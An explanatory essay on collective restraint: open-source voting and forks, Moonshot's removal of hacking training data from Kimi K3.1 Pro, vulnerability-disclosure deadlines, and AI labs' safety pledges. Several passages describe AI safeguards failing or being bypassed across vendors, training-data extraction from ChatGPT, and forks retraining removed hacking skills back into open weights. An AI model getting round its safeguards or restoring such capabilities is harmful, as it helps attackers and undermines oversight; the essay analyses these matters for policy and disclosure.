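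The core developers elected the first council in early 2019. Van Rossum won a seat, and so did Barry Warsaw, who had written one of the losing proposals and co-written another. So the people who lost the argument stayed, but this was a fairly easy case because the council plan beat every alternative and none of the voters stood to lose a business over it.

### One set of votes, three outcomes

The choice of rule matters more when opinion splits. Suppose nine developers of an open-weight model disagree about training data that teaches hacking. They can withhold it from the models they publish (A), include it with a warning (B), or have no rule (C). Four rank the options A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A.

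| Decision rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices (plurality) | A gets 4, C gets 3, B gets 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | B goes out and its 2 votes pass to C, which beats A 5–4 | C |
| Comparison in pairs | B beats A 5–4 and beats C 6–3 | B |
| Apache-style veto | One developer who prefers C vetoes A and then B | C |

The nine people's preferences are the same in every row. A wins under plurality, although five of the nine rank it last. Only two people rank B first, but it wins when the options are compared in pairs because everyone else ranks it second.

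Under Debian's rules, with C as the "none of the above" option, A drops out because only four of the nine people prefer it to C. B passes by six votes to three. It would also pass if the project required a two-to-one majority. If the project required three to one, B would fail and the nine would have no rule. A supermajority requirement makes the starting point harder to change, as a veto does.

Voters can also try to manipulate the count. Suppose C is an ordinary option, and the three voters who prefer it rank B last to hurt B's chances. Then A beats B 7–2, B beats C 6–3 and C beats A 5–4. Debian's method disregards the 5–4 result, so those three voters get A, the option they wanted least.

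The veto works only if the nine treat their question as a change to code and the objector has a technical reason. "Removing this data will make the model worse at finding its own security holes" would qualify, but "I prefer C" would not. If they treat it as a question of procedure, a simple majority can adopt B. They may therefore argue about whether the question is one of code or procedure before they vote.

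They should also decide what happens if nothing passes. In the example, the developers go on publishing without a rule, so a veto helps the least cautious developer, but it would help the most cautious if they had agreed not to publish anything until they had a rule. When labs need everyone's consent for a common safety rule, a veto usually helps the least cautious lab, because each can keep releasing models while they talk.

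### The fork

These rules restrain the people in charge partly because anyone who dislikes a decision can create a *fork*, a copy of the code that they develop under another name. A leader who ignores a large group of contributors may lose them to a fork. The threat is believable only if the group could maintain the fork, so a lone objector has much less power than ten of the most active developers.

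Suppose a contributor values a project run their way at 5, the same project run another way at 3, and a fork at 2. They will accept losing a vote, but they will fork if the majority treats them so badly that staying is worth less than 2 to them. The majority also loses when they leave, so both sides have a reason to compromise.

Forking a project can change how the original is run. In December 2014 several leading developers of Node.js, a widely used tool for running programs on servers, started a fork named io.js because they were unhappy with how the company Joyent controlled the project. In 2015 the two projects merged under a foundation with more open rules. Forking doesn't always change the original project. Opponents of systemd, Debian's new start-up software, started a fork called Devuan in 2014, but Debian kept systemd.

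Research suggests that formal rules are only part of what keeps projects going. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) follows Debian from 1993 to 2006. Debian's developers gradually accepted formal authority but limited it through democratic means, such as elections. As the project grew, they also came to value leaders who could build an organisation as well as write good code.

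In *Internet Success* (2012), Schweik and English compared successful and abandoned projects among more than 100,000 hosted on SourceForge. The successful ones tended to have committed leaders, clear goals and software the developers wanted to use themselves. Most projects were small, relied on informal norms and had few written rules.

These findings are encouraging about cooperation without an enforcer, but they offer little evidence about restraint. A project counts as successful if its contributors keep producing useful software, which most of them want to do anyway. The studies didn't test whether contributors would keep following a rule that put them behind a rival.

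### Project rules on AI-written code

Rules about AI-written code come closer to such a test, since a project that refuses it may lose contributions. In April 2024 the elected council of Gentoo, another free operating system, banned contributions made with AI language tools. It cited copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could reconsider if a tool appeared without these problems. NetBSD followed in May with a rule that developers need written approval from the core team to add AI-generated code, which is presumed to be "tainted". QEMU, which makes software for running one computer system inside another, adopted a ban in June 2025. But in October 2025 the council of Fedora, a version of Linux, allowed AI assistance as long as contributors disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

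Maintainers can reject a patch, but they can't reliably tell whether AI wrote it, so the bans depend largely on contributors' honesty. The bans also cover only part of what each project distributes. Gentoo mostly packages programs that other people write, and its ban doesn't stop it from packaging programs written with AI. Projects probably give up more by keeping a ban now than they did in 2024, because AI has become much better at programming. Each further year that Gentoo or NetBSD keeps its ban is therefore stronger evidence that such bans can last than the year before.

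### What "open-source AI" means, and what licences can do

AI developers don't agree on what it means for a model to be open source. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. Its definition requires developers to release the model's parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to release the data itself. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, argued that people can't properly study or change a model without its data. Supporters replied that developers often have no legal right to share it, so a stricter definition would exclude nearly every useful model.

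Meta, by contrast, objected that the definition was too strict. It called its Llama models open source, although their licence restricted who could use them and for what, and the definition allows neither restriction. The Open Source Initiative has no trademark on "open source", so it could only disagree publicly.

Developers use restrictive licences to try to keep some control over a model after publishing it. The Responsible AI Licences, which the research project BigScience used for its language model BLOOM in 2022, forbid a list of harmful uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. Meta's licence for Llama also forbade some uses, including military ones. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes anyway. Meta said this broke its terms, but it could not take the model back.

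A copyright holder can sue a company that it can find and that has assets to lose, which is perhaps why some licences now focus on commercial terms. Moonshot AI, a lab in Beijing, published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under terms that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The terms include commercial obligations that are unusual for open-weight models. A cloud company may well obey them, but they are unlikely to deter a criminal who runs the model on a private server. Use restrictions depend mostly on the goodwill of the people they apply to, as does robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away.

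### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to limit a model's abilities before anyone could copy it, which is roughly option A from the example. A developer might want to do this because safeguards can fail. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government bodies, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive hacking work.

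The new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in *reinforcement learning*, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

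To measure the effect, Moonshot gave its models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. A model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passed if it could make the program run code of its own choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

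| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Someone who wants to break into computers gets a far better tool than Moonshot's previous model, though a worse one than Moonshot could have released.

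The cuts put Moonshot behind DeepSeek's open model on this test, where it had been ahead, and some security firms would presumably have liked the stronger version. But the cuts don't seem to have hurt its main business much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Moonshot also had other reasons to look careful. The White House had accused it in July of using banned chips, and a week before the release China had proposed export controls that covered some AI hacking tools. The cuts are some evidence of restraint, but Moonshot didn't sacrifice enough to settle whether that restraint was sincere.

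AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim as "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because the limit is relative to other developers' models, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model next year and still meet that aim if those closed models improve.

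### Why a fork undoes restraint on published weights

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot has published the weights on Hugging Face and that Huawei has announced software support for running the model on Huawei's chips. Anyone can now fork K3.1 Pro and train it on the material that Moonshot removed.

How hard it is to restore a model's missing abilities depends on how the developer limited it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data from the start, and the model then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Moonshot made its cuts only in the later stages of training, and its model can already do 81 percent of the tasks, so only the remainder would have to be restored.

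A fork of an ordinary program has to attract users, and people who think it is worse can ignore it. But the people most interested in a model with its hacking skills restored would include criminals, and their victims can't protect themselves by choosing the original. A few users could do the damage even if almost everyone else preferred the careful version.

Suppose the nine developers adopt A and publish their model without the hacking data. Any of the five who ranked A last can download it the next day and start putting the skill back. In a code project, this freedom to leave stops a majority from abusing its power, but here it lets one person undo a decision meant to protect everyone else. If the nine had voted to keep the weights private and run the model as an online service, outsiders could not have forked it.

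## Setting a deadline alone: the disclosure of security flaws

The power to publish supports a rule in software security, although it undermines restraint on model weights. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and sets a date for making the details public. The maker never agreed to that date and usually has no legal duty to meet it, but most makers fix the flaw in time.

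### From private report to public details

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to read someone else's files. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is the practice of reporting one privately first and publishing it later. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder sends the *vendor*, the company or project that maintains the software, enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
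2. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch.
3. The vendor releases the patch, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue.
4. Users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, so that defenders can check the fix and other researchers can learn from it.

If a vendor doesn't answer, or many vendors share the flaw, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The oldest is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, published by CERT/CC, the center checks a report, decides whether to take the case and then tries to reach the vendor. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.

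This procedure grew out of a long argument. In the early 1990s finders reported flaws to the vendor or to CERT/CC, which generally kept them secret until a patch existed, so vendors could take as long as they liked. In 1993 frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list for *full disclosure*, which meant publishing everything about a flaw, often before a patch existed. They argued that attackers probably knew many of the flaws already, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that vendors responded to embarrassment. Their opponents replied that full disclosure showed people how to exploit flaws they could never have found themselves.

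In October 2000, CERT/CC told Bugtraq's readers that, as a compromise, it would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). GovTech quoted the security trainer Alan Paller, who objected that attackers didn't need 45 days but thought CERT/CC could not have satisfied both camps.

### The deadlines compared

Project Zero, a team at Google, has looked for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products since 2014. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In a 2020 trial, it waited until day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw much earlier. In 2021 it switched to a "90+30" rule, which gave users 30 days to install any patch released before the deadline (Willis 2021). If a vendor released a fix on day 80, Project Zero would publish the details on day 110, but if there was no fix, it would publish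 them on day 90. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for 14 more days, and Project Zero would then publish on day 120.

That rule lasted until 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero had dropped both the 30 days and the grace period and would shorten the deadline in two steps.

| Vendor releases a fix on | 90+30 rule (2021 to November 2026) | "Full 90" (now) | "Full 60" (from 2 February 2027) | "Full 30" (from 3 January 2028) |
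|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Details on day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with grace | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 80, its users now have ten days to update before the details come out, instead of 30. From February, the details will come out 20 days before such a fix. But if a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20, its users now have 70 days to update, which is more than they used to have.

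Other finders have set different deadlines. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives 45 days, with exceptions for unusually serious or trivial flaws and for those that require changes to a standard. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, gives 120 days with no extensions, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Finders and vendors share a norm that the vendor gets some time before the public gets the details, but nobody negotiated a common deadline and none has become standard. A vendor may therefore have reports with three different deadlines at once.

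### Why vendors believe the threat

Suppose rushing out a fix costs a vendor 5 units, and publication of an unfixed flaw would cost it 20 in lost customers and emergency work. The vendor does better to rush if it thinks the chance of publication is above one in four. Project Zero's FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025) lists only ten extensions in 2,103 cases, so a vendor with no special excuse should consider publication almost certain.

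The finder can carry out this threat without anyone's help or permission, and with little extra effort because the report is already written. By contrast, a lab that punishes a rival by racing takes on extra risk and expense, and it may first have to persuade other labs to join in. Everyone can also see whether the finder kept its word. Project Zero labels the reports it publishes after a missed deadline, and it has a reason to be consistent because it deals with the same vendors year after year.

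Project Zero also applies the rule to Google, its employer. Schoen (2022) counted 56 fixed flaws in Google products from 2019 to 2021. Google fixed 53 of them by day 90, two during the grace period and one after it. If the team only wanted to embarrass Google's competitors, it would probably have exempted Google.

Project Zero has relaxed the rule when applying it strictly seemed unreasonable. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled monthly patch, and Microsoft complained publicly. The team introduced the grace period the next month. The longest extension it has given, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

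The threat's one serious defect is that carrying it out can hurt the vendor's users, who did nothing wrong. This matters less if the finder seldom has to carry it out. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 unpatched flaws, under 5 percent of its cases.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared when flaws became public with when vendors released patches. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical model accounts for other differences between disclosed and undisclosed flaws.

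Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from the study, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch flaws that were already public than those only they knew about. The post suggests this was because finders tended to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took about 35 percent longer when disclosure was private. That figure deserves little weight, because the model fitted the data poorly and because, as the post describes its variables, the positive coefficient on private disclosure would normally mean faster patches.

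Project Zero's own history is easier to interpret. Its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Once the researchers set deadlines, vendors met most of them, fixing about 85 percent of flaws within 90 days. The share was 85 percent of 154 flaws in Google (2015), 294 of 346 in Schoen's figures for 2019 to 2021, and 1,629 of 1,927 in the FAQ's figures for February 2015 to July 2025, with another 238 fixed in the grace period.

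Vendors improved early, and the share who met the deadline then hardly changed for ten years. Average fix times fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Microsoft's average fell from 85 days to 76, and Linux's from 32 to 15. But Schoen warns that the samples are small and that researchers may have looked at different products in different years.

None of this evidence has a control group, and some of the gain may have come from vendors putting off other reports. Schoen suspects that vendors act faster on Project Zero's reports because they know it will publish. If a vendor moves an engineer from a serious flaw with no deadline to a lesser one with 20 days left, its users may be less safe. Project Zero replies that the problem would shrink if more finders set deadlines, because vendors would have to hire enough people and rank flaws by their impact. That seems reasonable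 to expect of Microsoft, but less so of two volunteers who maintain a free file converter.

Deadlines probably do make vendors fix the flaws they cover sooner. It's much less clear how far they improve security as a whole.

### The danger to users

The oldest objection to a deadline is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had used. When someone published working attack code before a patch existed, criminals gained a head start and companies felt no extra urgency to fix the problem. The study is stronger evidence against full disclosure than against a 90-day deadline, because it covered only flaws that attackers went on to use and because attack code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw.

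Project Zero answers in its FAQ that its reports usually describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot of work. Anyone capable of that work could probably find another flaw. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

AI has weakened this answer. Silvanovich writes that language models help attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that defenders should assume it takes no time. Project Zero dropped the 30 days for this reason, since they gave users a false sense that the details were still secret. Even before AI, a patch could reveal a flaw long before users had the fix. By Schoen's figures, patches for WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, were public for an average of 61 days before Apple released them to users.

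But if AI can turn a patch into an attack almost at once, it can presumably do much the same with a published report of an unfixed flaw, and users then have no patch to install. Silvanovich accepts that publishing unfixed flaws could still harm users in the short term, which is why Project Zero is cutting the deadline in stages.

### More flaws than people can fix

The other main objection concerns maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and AI made it much more pressing in 2026. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on one academic test of finding vulnerabilities rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs added to the public catalogue in 2026 by 9 November.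 That is nearly double the total for all of 2025.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented example. It began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes counts of flaws. The May figures below come from an announcement posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

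| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. They were fixing flaws faster than in the spring, but the number of unfixed flaws still tripled.

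VulnCheck gives a harsher figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, which Poireault (2026) repeated in the trade press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 37,966 include every flaw Claude suspected, most of which Anthropic had not reported to maintainers. It seems fairer to compare the 629 known fixes with the 5,087 reports, which gives 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found that only part of it held up. Cornelißen adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

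VulnCheck also took about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of the company's own findings.

VulnCheck's claims about the quality of reports are better supported. Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2 percent of findings as real flaws, but that figure covers only those that outside security firms had reviewed, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without such a review. Anthropic's newer scanning service sends results directly to projects that sign up for it. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, read and rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

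A deadline can't do much when a team receives reports faster than it can fix the flaws. Suppose a project receives 200 valid reports on one day and can fix 20 flaws a month. After 90 days, the team has fixed 60. If the finder then publishes the reports, attackers can learn of 140 unfixed flaws. With a 30-day deadline, they could learn of 180. The threat of publication works on a vendor that could go faster, but this team is already working as fast as it can and needs ten months to fix everything. If the finder instead sent 20 reports a month, the team would meet every deadline. But it wouldn't hear about the last 20 flaws until the tenth month, and an attacker with a similar AI model might find them first.

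AI could also help fix flaws, though perhaps less than vendors hope. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. Newer models have replaced both, and six difficult flaws aren't typical of the thousands in the queue. Still, Anthropic named the human work of checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

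### Shorter deadlines in spite of the queue

Finders responded to the flood by giving vendors less time. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will also publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The main reason given in both announcements is that if one AI model can find a flaw, someone else is now more likely to find it too.

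Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance each month that an attacker independently finds a given flaw. Over 90 days the risk is about 6 percent, which may be worth accepting to get a careful fix. If the monthly chance rises to 20 percent, the 90-day risk is 49 percent, and a fix within 30 days would cut it to 20 percent. But a shorter deadline reduces the risk only if it leads to an earlier fix. If the vendor can't work any faster, more attackers will simply learn about the flaw sooner.

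When Project Zero consulted vendors, some raised a version of this point, warning that companies that couldn't meet a very short deadline might stop trying. In 2021, the average fix took 52 days, but Apple averaged 64 and Microsoft 76, so both would have to become much faster even to meet the 60-day deadline that starts in February.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether serious flaws should have a shorter deadline. Silvanovich argues that all flaws should have the same deadline because severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. With Anthropic's two deadlines, an overloaded team at least knows what to fix first, so they seem more useful than a single deadline to the project with 200 reports. Anthropic also tries to ease the load on maintainers by including a patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with them before it sends a large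 batch.

Anthropic also admits in its announcement that it had not published some serious flaws that had passed its existing 90-day deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days instead. This was probably kinder to users than publishing on time, but vendors who read the announcement learn that Anthropic may not publish on time when many projects are late at once. Project Zero has kept its deadline for over a decade, mostly while sending a manageable number of reports to large companies. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and the 60-day deadline will show whether it still publishes on time when far more flaws remain unfixed.

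### Flaws in AI models

Someone who finds a way past an AI model's safeguards could follow the same steps, and some researchers have. In 2023 a group found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes making this routine. Researchers would follow rules of conduct and report flaws on a standard form that records the system, its version and how to reproduce the problem. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover harmful behaviour as well as conventional security holes. A coordination centre would pass each report on to everyone affected.

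A coordination centre such as CERT/CC matters because many models can share one flaw. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two ways to bypass safety guardrails that worked on services from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. A finder who told only OpenAI would have left the others exposed. Open-weight models make coordinating disclosure harder. Suppose 40 companies have built products on one such model. If the finder tells all 40, the secret will probably leak, but if the finder tells only the original developer, the others may not hear of the flaw until attackers do. Shared software components pose a similar problem, but people who find flaws in them usually know who maintains the code. With AI, there is no agreed recipient for reports of a flaw in a model that other companies have since retrained.

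It is also hard to say when a developer has fixed the flaw. In ordinary software, a programmer can often replace the faulty lines. An AI lab usually trains the model to refuse certain requests or adds a filter, and either may stop the reported attack but miss a slight variation. Suppose a lab announces a fix on day 80 and someone gets round it on day 85. Under the 90+30 rule, the lab and the finder would have to agree on whether day 80 counted. Under "Full 90" they wouldn't, because the details come out on day 90 either way. Project Zero adopted "Full 90" partly because it was spending too much time arguing with vendors about what counted as fixed, so "Full 90" may suit AI better than the rule it replaced.

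A fixed date for publishing everything is still a poor choice for some AI flaws. If the details would help someone make a weapon, or if the flaw also works on an open-weight model, publication could do lasting harm. People who find software flaws have tried two forms of partial disclosure that could help. In a 2025 trial, Project Zero announced within a week of reporting each flaw which vendor and product it affected and when the deadline would expire, but gave no technical details. Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. Anthropic's ledger lists a *hash* of each finding, a short code computed from the report's text that would change if anyone altered the text. When the report comes out, anyone can check that it matches. A finder could use both methods to put public pressure on a lab without revealing how to get past its safeguards.

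The pressure might be weaker on AI labs than on software companies, however. People post ways round new models' safeguards so often that a lab may not lose many customers over one more. The lab also has more power over the finder. Researchers can often study a program on their own computers, but they have to test a closed AI model through the lab's service. The lab can close their accounts or claim that they broke its terms of use.

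A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. In 2024, Longpre and other researchers called for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. They suggested that independent reviewers help decide who acted in good faith, because a lab deciding alone could refuse to protect a critic. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state bills had a safe harbour for researchers who use AI models to look for flaws in other software.

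Labs can also warn each other privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and worrying capabilities. This solves part of the problem of whom to tell, because a member that finds a flaw in its own model can tell five rivals whose models may have it too. Each member has some reason to do so, since it may need a warning in return. These warnings go further than the incident reports that some laws require labs to send to governments.

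No Chinese lab was a party to the agreement when the Forum announced it, although the flaws in CERT/CC's note also affected DeepSeek. The announcement also set no public deadline. If a member receives a warning and does nothing, its customers won't learn of the flaw on day 90 unless an independent researcher finds it and publishes it.

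## Writing a company's own safety promise

An AI company that keeps a promise to hold back a dangerous model may lose customers and months of work, whereas a security researcher can keep a disclosure deadline just by publishing a report. The company also usually has to write its promise before anyone has built such a model. Once the model exists, the company will have strong reasons to interpret the promise in its own favor.

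### Four drafting choices

Suppose a lab promises not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has strong safeguards. If the promise is unconditional, outsiders only need to watch this one lab, and rivals who were waiting for somebody to go first may follow. But if careless labs carry on, customers may move to their models and end up less safe. Making the promise conditional on what other labs do protects the lab against this, so it may be willing to promise more. However, outsiders then have to trust whoever judges whether the condition holds, which is usually the lab itself.

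The lab also has to decide how easily it can change the promise. A fixed rule is harder to abandon under pressure, but rules about machines that don't exist yet will contain mistakes. One compromise is to allow changes but make the lab wait before any looser rule takes effect. Suppose the wait is six months and the lab's new model fails a safety test in May. The lab can't rewrite the test that day and release the model. It has to fix the model or hold it back until November.

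Someone may also need the power to grant exceptions. A chief executive can decide within hours but is under the most pressure to release the model. A board is slower, and its members may own shares. Outside trustees have less to gain from an exception, but they depend on the company for information.

Finally, a rival may release an equally dangerous model without safeguards. A clause that frees the lab from its promise in this case makes some sense, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can then use the rival's. But if every lab has this clause, the least careful lab can free all the others from their promises.

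### When each lab waits for the others

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why conditional behaviour is hard to predict. Each person in his model of a crowd joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and that number is the person's *threshold*.

Suppose five labs will each comply with a safety rule if at least 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others do, respectively. The first lab complies regardless, so the second joins, then the third, and so on until all five comply. If the second lab's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first lab would comply, because every other lab would need at least two others to comply first. A small change in one lab's threshold would reduce the number of labs complying from five to one. An observer who saw only one lab comply might wrongly conclude that the other four didn't care about safety.

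An *assurance contract* can solve this problem. It binds nobody until a stated number of parties have signed, just as a crowdfunding site charges backers only if a project reaches its target. If the contract takes effect only when all five labs sign, each lab can sign safely, because it will be bound only if the other four are too. Once all five sign, every lab's threshold is met and full membership returns.

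The contract has limits even at the start. A single refusal blocks it, though the labs could require only four signatures instead. It also can't attract a lab that does better by racing no matter what the others do.

The contract also cannot stop a lab from leaving later, unless some court has authority over every signer. The damage depends on which lab leaves. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the other labs react as follows.

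| Lab that leaves | Who leaves next | Labs still complying |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 4 | Nobody | 4 |
| Threshold 3 | The lab with threshold 4 | 3 |
| Either lab with threshold 2 | Those with thresholds 4 and 3, then the other 2 | 1 |
| Threshold 0 | All the rest, starting with threshold 4 | 0 |

The agreement survives the loss of its most reluctant member but collapses if the most committed one gives up.

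### Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its Charter of April 2018. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. The clause is unusual because it depends on a rival's good conduct. However, OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it could reject every one.

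Anthropic's promise was more detailed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level requires stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay new models if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

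The 2023 policy also said, in a footnote, that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, but it could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.

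In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The main promise remained, and the executive summary of version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

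Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this had not happened yet. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic "cannot commit" to following those recommendations alone. Semafor reported that a board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

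The promise to pause lasted 29 months, but Anthropic never announced a pause under it. So no one can know how long the promise would have lasted once a pause became necessary.

### What replaced the pause

Some of Anthropic's promises are still unconditional. It will keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 against people who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. It also publishes a roadmap of safety work, which it describes as a set of goals rather than hard commitments.

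Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on competitors. The table sums up the appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
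| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| At least one such competitor can't make that case | No promise to delay |

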